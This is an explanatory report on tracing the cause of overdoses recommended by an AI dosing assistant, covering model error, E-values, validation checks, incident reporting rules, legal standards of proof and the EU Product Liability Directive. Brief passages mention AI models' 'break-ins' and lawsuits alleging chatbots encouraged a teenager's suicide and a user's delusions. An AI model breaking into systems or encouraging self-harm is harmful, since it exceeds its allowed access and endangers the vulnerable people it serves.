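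The choice between the additive and multiplicative models matters much more for a patient at clinic 4, which kept the old model. The additive model gives 0.80 for this patient, with a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.85, while the multiplicative model gives 0.55, far outside that interval. Both estimates are extrapolations, because no clinic used the old model with the faulty feed for more than half of its recommendations. The investigators should report both estimates, since averaging them to 0.68 would hide the disagreement and produce a figure that neither model supports.

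### Adding a term for the model's own error

Running several models helps only if one of them is roughly right. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to allow for errors that no available model captures. They illustrated it with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia. In words, their equation is:

observation = model's prediction + model error + random error

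Model error is the systematic gap between the prediction and the truth that would remain even with the best possible inputs. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate it together with the model's unknown quantities. Before looking at the data, the investigator has to state how large the error might be and how smoothly it varies across conditions.

The model error could be a separate amount for each clinic, to allow for differences in patients and staff that the exposure matrix leaves out. The table includes this error along with the uncertainties already counted. It also gives the chance that the predictions would fit the four counts at least as closely as they do.

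| Typical model error at each clinic, per 1,000 | Range for the feed | Chance of a fit this close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.76 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.21 to 0.88 | 5% |

The close fit is some evidence against a typical model error of 2, but it can't distinguish well between 0 and 1. Four counts and two unknown effects leave too little information to measure the model error. The mogp-emulator *Discussion*, part of the guidance for a statistical software package, recommends relying on expert judgement when observations are this scarce. Here that would mean asking people who know the clinics how much overdose rates would differ between clinics if they all had identical software. The investigators should get that answer before they see how it changes the result.

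A harder problem arises when the model error follows the same pattern as a suspected cause. If clinics that used the faulty feed more also had more kidney patients, either the feed or the model error could explain the extra overdoses, and the counts would look the same. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show this with a simple example. Ignoring model error made their estimates biased and overconfident. Including it gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but recovering the true values of the model's unknown quantities also required realistic prior knowledge about the error.

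Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise explain that the method can estimate those quantities badly while still predicting well. This is a serious limitation for tracing harms, because an investigator needs to separate the feed's effect from the model error. An engineer who only wants to forecast next month's overdoses can tolerate some confusion between the two, as long as the total is right.

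*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) reviews several ways to reduce the confusion. One is to measure more than one outcome, or the same outcome under several conditions. For the clinics, a suitable second outcome would be overdoses of drugs that the kidneys don't clear, which could already serve as a tracer.

Smyl also describes a method for cases where an accurate model is too slow to use throughout. Investigators run the slow model and a simpler one on the same sample of inputs, and record the average difference between their outputs and how much it varies. They then correct the simple model's predictions by the average difference and add the variation to the random error. At Trail, for instance, modellers could have used the three-dimensional grid model to measure the plume formula's errors. The correction only brings the simple model closer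 to the slow one, so any mistake that both share would remain.

### Estimating the model and the sources together

Some of the uncertainty in a model comes from its settings. The grid model of the smelter at Trail needs values for how quickly the wind strengthens with height and how rough the ground is, which nobody had measured directly. Hosseini and Stockie had fixed them at plausible values. García and colleagues instead estimated them, along with the emissions from the four sources, from the nine dust jars.

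García and colleagues first used the Sobol total index to check which of five settings mattered. The index measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from one setting, including its interactions with the others. It runs from 0 for a setting with no effect to 1 for a setting involved in all of the variation. Wind strengthening and ground roughness accounted for most of the variation. They fixed two of the other three settings and let the third vary because it was closely connected with roughness.

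Each run of the grid model took about two hours, far too long for the million steps of García and colleagues' sampling method. They therefore ran it 64 times with carefully spaced settings and fitted a statistical approximation, called an emulator, which took a fraction of a second per run. The estimated emissions hardly changed between emulators built from 16, 32 and 64 runs.

The jar measurements revealed little about the settings. García and colleagues had allowed only values from 0 to 0.6 for wind strengthening, and the 68% range around the estimate of 0.35 still ran from 0.15 to 0.55. Even so, letting the settings vary noticeably lowered the estimate for one of the two largest sources. García and colleagues suspect that Hosseini and Stockie had overestimated that source because their fixed settings did not suit the weather.

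García and colleagues also got wider ranges, which they call more realistic. Most of the extra width came from assuming noisier measurements, and only some of it from the uncertain settings. They chose the noise level partly to keep the results close to the engineers' estimates, which they had also used as their prior, so the agreement between the results and those estimates is weaker support than it looks. For the two smallest sources, the data barely changed the prior.

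The clinics could estimate clinic 3's exposure in the same way. The four overdose counts are nearly three times as probable with an exposure of 0.6 as with an exposure of 1.0, using the best-fitting effects in each case. Joint estimation would therefore move the exposure a little below 0.8 and raise the probability for the feed by less than 0.01. That change hardly justifies the effort, and recovering the laboratory's messages would be far more informative.

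### An unmeasured common cause

Confounding is another possible source of error. The investigators can't adjust for a factor they haven't measured, such as patients having weaker kidneys on the wards that used the faulty feed, but they can calculate how strong the confounding would have to be to change their conclusion.

The E-value is a popular measure of this, and the E stands for "evidence", according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023). It is the smallest relative risk that would have to link the unmeasured factor with both the suspected cause and the harm for the factor to explain the whole association. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula as

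E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the relative risk. For the feed, RR is 2.2 and the E-value is about 3.8. Weak kidneys could therefore explain the whole association only if, for example, they were 3.8 times as common among patients whose readings came through the faulty feed and also made an overdose 3.8 times as likely. A weaker link on one side would require a stronger one on the other. At the lower end of the confidence interval, where RR is 1.66, the E-value is 2.7.

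These figures make it hard to believe that the feed had no effect, but a court may ask whether the feed was more likely than not to have been necessary for a particular overdose. For that question, the formula should use the ratio of the observed relative risk to 2, which is 1.10, and the result is only 1.4. A factor that was 1.4 times as common among patients exposed to the faulty feed, and that made overdoses 1.4 times as likely, could bring the relative risk down to 2. The conclusion that the feed caused some overdoses is therefore much more secure than the conclusion that it probably caused any particular one.

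A small effect can have an E-value that looks reassuring. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) reports a rate ratio of 1.089 (a 9% increase) for deaths at two levels of exposure. The E-value for that ratio is 1.40, and whether that is high depends on which unmeasured factors are plausible. The E-value applies only to the confounding that remains after adjusting for measured factors, so the same number means more in a study that adjusted for age and illness than in one that didn't.

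*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticises some E-value analyses for assuming that the unmeasured factor is equally strongly linked with the cause and the harm, and that everyone exposed to the cause has the factor. Real factors seldom meet both assumptions. The clinics' estimate of 2.2 also comes from a model of four clinics instead of a direct comparison of patients, so its E-value is only a rough guide.

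The 2023 paper on medical products includes an alternative, the G-value, that is easier to explain to a doctor. It is the distance from "no effect" to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The interval for the feed's effect runs from 5.2 to 11.1 extra overdoses per 1,000, so the G-value is 5.2. If all the biases together amounted to less than 5.2 overdoses per 1,000, the interval would still exclude zero. Clinicians can discuss whether differences between patients could plausibly cause that much bias.

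### How many cases the bounds need

Before collecting more data, the clinics need to know how much would be enough. Li, Mao and Pearl (2022) found that 6,147 people in an experiment and another 6,147 from ordinary records would always be enough to estimate each bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, reduced this to 1,921 of each. The earlier calculation had simply added the margins of error from the separate parts of the formula. Cheng and colleagues instead added the variances of independent parts, the same rule that turns errors of 3 and 4 into 5. The margin of error is then at most

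1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)),

where m is the number of people in the experiment and n is the number in ordinary records.

Both figures allow for the worst case. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people of each kind. That is an easier target, because many individual estimates can still be off by more than the average.

The figure of 1,921 doesn't apply to the probability of necessity, because calculating that probability involves dividing by the share of people who had the cause and suffered the harm. When the harm is rare, this share is tiny, and a small error in it has a large effect on the result. Suppose the clinics compared two groups of recommendations from the updated model, one with the faulty feed and one without, and found overdose rates of 15 and 6.8 per 1,000, respectively. With 1,921 recommendations in each group, the margin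 of error would be about 0.30. Reducing it to 0.05 would require about 67,000 recommendations in each group, far more than the four clinics have.

A replay needs much less data because it can use a case where the harm is common. The patient at clinic 3 received an overdose recommendation in 59% of the unchanged runs, so about 470 runs with each reading would give a margin of 0.05.

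## Checking the finding and reporting it to a standard of proof

A precise estimate can still be wrong, so before publishing their finding, the investigators should run checks that it could fail.

| Check | What the investigators do | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Planted causes | Run the method on invented data whose causes they chose | A method that gives wrong answers or ranges that are too narrow |
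| No culprit | Run it on a period when neither fault was present | A method that always finds something to blame |
| Unaffected outcomes | Count harms that the suspected cause could not have changed | A hidden difference between the groups |
| Records held back | Predict data that the estimate did not use | A model that fits only the data it has seen |
| Strongest rival | Ask someone to argue in writing for another cause | An explanation that nobody tested |
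| Second team | Give the same records to people who haven't seen the answer | A result that depends on one team's choices |

To avoid an "inverse crime", investigators should plant causes using a different model from the one they are testing. Suppose they invent overdose rates in which the effects of the two faults multiply, with the update raising the rate 3.35 times and the feed 2.25 times. They then apply their usual method, which adds the effects. For patients exposed to both faults, the method gives a probability of 0.53 that the feed was necessary, close to the planted 0.56. For patients on the old model it gives 0.80, though the planted value is still 0.56. The method is therefore reliable only for patients exposed to both faults, as in the comparison of the two models.

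For the check with no culprit, the clinics could take 40 earlier periods without either fault and analyze them as if each clinic already had its later exposure. A 95% range for the feed's effect should exclude zero by mistake in about 2 of the 40. If it does so in 10, the ranges are too narrow. The language-model judges that Du and Chen tested failed a similar check by naming a culprit in all 300 accidents that had none.

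Investigators can check the finding at Clinic 3 by looking at outcomes that the feed could not have affected. All the clinic's recommendations came from the updated model, but 8,000 used the faulty feed and 2,000 did not. For drugs that the kidneys don't clear, the overdose rate should be about the same in both groups. If it is twice as high where the feed was used, those wards probably differ in some other way, such as having sicker patients or fewer staff.

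The investigators can also leave out each clinic in turn, estimate the two effects from the other three, and predict the overdose rate at the one they left out.

| Clinic left out | Predicted overdoses per 1,000 | Actual | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.0 |

Every prediction is off by less than its typical error, so the model passes. The result for clinic 1 is weak evidence, because the prediction made without that clinic's data is so uncertain that any plausible result would pass. The check also cannot distinguish the feed from another cause that always accompanied it.

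Whoever argues for a rival cause should say what the records would show if it were the true cause. The strongest rival explanation to the feed is probably that the wards using it had patients with weaker kidneys. If so, those wards should have had more overdoses even before the unit error began, which the clinics can look up. Anthropic might have dropped its first explanation for its models' break-ins before September if someone had been required to write the opposing case in July.

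A second team is useful because reasonable analysts can make different choices. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. At the clinics, a second team might define an overdose differently or exclude unclear charts, but it can't correct an error in the records that both teams share.

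### Hindsight and the last visible error

Once people know that something ended badly, they tend to think the danger was easier to see than it was. Robert Caplan and two colleagues measured this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

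To reduce this bias, the clinics could remove the outcomes from the charts before anyone judges the pharmacists. They should also mix in charts of patients who were not harmed. If reviewers criticise the checking just as often in those charts, poor checking may be common at the clinic, and it would be unfair to single out the pharmacist whose patient was injured.

Investigators also tend to stop at the last error before the harm. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The chief inspector of air accidents gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level when the crew were unsure of their position. A royal commission under the judge Peter Mahon later traced the dominant cause to the airline, which had changed the coordinates in the flight computer hours before departure without telling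 the crew. The change moved the route from over open water to over the mountain.

Both explanations can be right in the but-for sense, since the crash might not have happened if the captain had stayed high. But an airline that accepted only the first would have trained its pilots and kept its method of changing routes. In the dosing case, the missing check by a pharmacist is the last visible error, like the captain's descent, and the wrong unit corresponds to the coordinates.

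Investigators have no obvious point at which to stop tracing causes. The engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that they usually stop at a familiar cause they know how to fix, so the stopping point can depend more on what they know than on what happened in the accident. An investigator who never stops will end up blaming something as vague as the clinic's culture. A practical compromise is to go back at least one step beyond the last human error and record the reason for the chosen stopping point.

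### What each reader needs

The evidence a finding needs depends on what people will do with it.

| Purpose | What the finding has to show | Mistake to avoid most |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A repair would probably do more good than harm | Leaving a dangerous fault in place |
| Report to a regulator | A causal link is reasonably likely | Reporting too late |
| Damages claim | The cause was more likely than not behind this person's injury | Deciding wrongly for either side |

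The clinics already have enough evidence to act on prevention. Even at the bottom of its range, 5.2 extra overdoses per 1,000 recommendations, the feed would account for 78 overdoses in the 15,000 recommendations that used it. Correcting a unit takes little effort and would be worth doing on much weaker evidence.

Regulators also require reports before the cause is certain. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. After a death, a suspicion of a causal link is enough, and the limit is 10 days. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. If the dosing assistant counts as a medical device, its maker would instead report overdoses under the EU's medical device rules, which already apply and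 require a report when a causal relationship is "reasonably possible". A probability of 0.54 easily meets either test, and 0.39 would too.

US requirements are less settled. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It also put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

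A report to a regulator can therefore name a cause that the provider later rules out. The provider should label the cause as suspected, because a claimant's lawyer may read the report as an admission.

### Whether 0.39 to 0.70 is "more likely than not"

Civil courts in the United States and Britain usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. For a patient who had both faults and whose log is lost, the clinics put the probability that the feed was necessary for the overdose at 0.54, with a range of 0.39 to 0.70. Lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether such an estimate meets this standard.

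Those who think 0.54 is enough compare it with 0.5 and ignore the range, because a court has to decide on the evidence it has. A wide range means that new evidence could move the estimate a long way, but in either direction, so the claim is no less probable today. Courts that follow this rule will also make the fewest wrong decisions over many cases if the estimates are sound. If the errors here follow a bell curve, there is roughly a 70% chance that the true figure is above 0.5. That chance would be higher if wrong readings sometimes protect patients.

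Those who disagree point to the bottom of the range, where the feed was probably not necessary. Scientists don't normally claim an effect when their 95% range includes no effect, and some critics would hold claimants to the same rule. Others object to relying on statistics alone, however strong. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her into a parked car at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the mathematical odds were not enough to prove the bus was that company's.

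The first answer fits the legal question better. The 95% level is a scientific convention, and a court that adopted it would reject many valid claims to avoid a few invalid ones. But 0.54 is very close to the 0.5 threshold, and the E-value of 1.4 means that quite weak confounding could bring it down to that level. A judge could reasonably also want evidence specific to the patient.

The patient at clinic 3 has such evidence. The replay gives 0.81, with a range of 0.72 to 0.88, which should satisfy both camps that the wrong unit led to the overdose recommendation. Doctors would still have to show that the overdose caused the injury.

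The standard also varies between countries. German judges must normally be convinced that a claim is true, with enough certainty to silence doubt for practical purposes. A probability of 0.54 falls far short of that, and even 0.81 might not be enough without other evidence.

### A chatbot lawsuit over causation

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They accuse the company of supplying a defective product that encouraged their son and of failing to warn them about known dangers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors going back several years before he first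 used it.

The earlier risk factors matter because they make it more likely that he would have died even without the chatbot. They can't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since a death can have several but-for causes and a vulnerable person may be easier to harm. If the parents' allegations about the other messages are right, the natural comparison is with a chatbot that gave the same 100 referrals without any encouragement.

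OpenAI also argues that the teenager's own "misuse" led to the harm, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its filing says the misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", so OpenAI could argue either that ChatGPT had no causal role or that the company is only partly responsible. The family's lawyer replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. Breaking the terms of service may affect who is to blame, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's replies had no effect.

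The main difficulty here is establishing what the teenager would have done if the model had replied differently. OpenAI has submitted the chats to the court under seal, and an investigator with access to the model could replay them to measure how often it gave dangerous replies. But a replay cannot show how he would have acted after a different reply, so a court has to rely on other evidence, such as his messages to other people and the opinions of psychiatrists.

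A ruling in another case shows why each harm needs its own finding. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, and his estate claims that neither death would have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. A separate suit on behalf of his mother's estate is before a state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's death that way.

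Some defences would apply even if a claimant could prove but-for causation. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI. The company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI was again seeking dismissal on 25 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

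### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. Older products stay under the previous law, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The vendor's update to the dosing assistant might count.

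An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, by Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), explains that this can be hard even when the defendant hands over its documents, training data and logs, because an expert still has to work out why an opaque and unpredictable system behaved as it did.

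The directive first gives claimants access to evidence. If they present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A defendant who needs evidence from the claimant can ask for it in the same way.

The directive also tells courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

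| What has happened, or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
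| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The fourth row could help the injured patients most. If a court finds the assistant defective because it accepted kidney readings without checking their unit, the court would presume that the defect caused the overdose, since an overdose is the kind of damage one would expect from that defect. The patients would then not need the 0.54, and the vendor would have to show that the overdose had another cause.

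Under the last row, a claimant must still show that something is "likely". If courts read that as more likely than not, patients with a probability of 0.54 would gain little in a country that already uses that standard, but much more in Germany, where the ordinary standard is higher.

None of this applies to a claim that the clinic was negligent because its pharmacist skipped the check. National law governs claims based on fault. A separate AI Liability Directive would have dealt with them, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

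### How far member states have adopted it

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

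At least two more countries have finished since then. Germany published its Act on 27 October. Latvia's parliament passed its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, so its total was already too low. Ireland says it will meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

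The delay matters to injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country implements the directive, they have to rely on its existing law. Once the deadline has passed, judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national versions also differ, even though the directive allows little variation. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant face excessive difficulties, which would make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this change.

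Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, as well as from the defendant. In the dosing case, a patient who sued the vendor could ask the court to order the laboratory to hand over its original messages. If the laboratory refused without a valid reason, it could face penalties, but its refusal would not lead the court to presume a defect.

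### When the defendant has lost the logs

A presumption decides who loses when there is too little evidence to establish what happened, but it adds no information about what happened. If the vendor has to disprove a causal link, for example, it has to pay damages when the logs that might have disproved the link are gone.

The directive is less clear about lost logs. A defendant can disclose only what it has, so a vendor that deleted its logs before anyone complained has not clearly failed to disclose them. A patient might argue that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule by not keeping the logs, but the AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet, and the vendor could reply that logs don't prevent overdoses. Even if the court presumed a defect, it would not automatically presume causation. The rule that presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect applies once a defect "has been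 established", and courts may have to decide whether a presumed defect counts as established.

US federal courts are more lenient toward a party that loses records. They can tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

The argument for a presumption is that the vendor controls the logs and can keep them cheaply, while the patient can do nothing to save them. Without some penalty, a company might be better off deleting evidence. Jones Day warns, however, that presumptions could significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof in practice.

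Either rule makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose 20 of the patients without logs had both faults. On the clinics' estimate, a correct reading would have prevented about 11 of their overdoses. If each patient had to prove causation from their own log, none could, and about 11 would wrongly receive nothing. If the court presumed that the wrong reading caused every overdose and the defendant couldn't disprove it, all 20 would receive damages, including about 9 who would have had an overdose anyway.

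A more serious objection is that the wrong party may pay. The laboratory may have sent the wrong unit, while the vendor lost its logs through an innocent disk failure. Under the European Union directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the patient. The vendor could try to recover the money from another business that is liable under the directive, but the laboratory may not be one. Even if it is, the vendor would have to prove the laboratory's part, possibly without the logs it lost. A manufacturer may also have agreed by contract to give up its right to recover from a small software supplier.

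This objection is a better reason to narrow the presumption than to reject it. Courts could reserve it for defendants that had a duty to keep the logs or could easily have kept them, and could let defendants rebut it with group evidence. If the clinics' rates had put the feed's probability at 0.1 with a narrow range, and differences between patients could not explain such a low figure, it would be strange to hold the feed responsible just because the individual logs were gone.

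### The written finding

The investigators should write one finding that all these readers can use, and leave blame out of it. It should state the contrast next to the estimate. For the patient at clinic 3, they would write a separate finding based on the replay. For overdoses in which both faults were present, the finding could read:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cause | A laboratory feed sent kidney readings to the dosing assistant in the wrong unit. |
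| Contrast | The same patients and the same updated model, with readings in the right unit. |
| Estimate | Correct readings would have prevented about 54% of these overdoses. |
| Range | 39% to 70%, allowing for chance, the earlier overdose rate and clinic 3's exposure to the feed. If the clinics also differ in unmeasured ways by about 1 overdose per 1,000, the range is 33% to 76%. |
| Assumptions | Patients who received wrong readings were otherwise no more likely to have an overdose. A wrong reading never prevented an overdose; if it sometimes did, the share is higher than estimated. |
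| Missing records | Logs for 36 of the 60 injured patients, and some of the laboratory's messages to clinic 3. Between 25% and 85% of the injured patients had a reading in the wrong unit. |
| What would change it | Evidence that wards using the feed already had more overdoses before the unit error began would lower the estimate. So would a similar rise, on those wards only, in overdoses of drugs that the kidneys don't clear. If the laboratory's messages show that only 60% of clinic 3's recommendations used the faulty feed, instead of 80%, the estimate would rise to 57%. |
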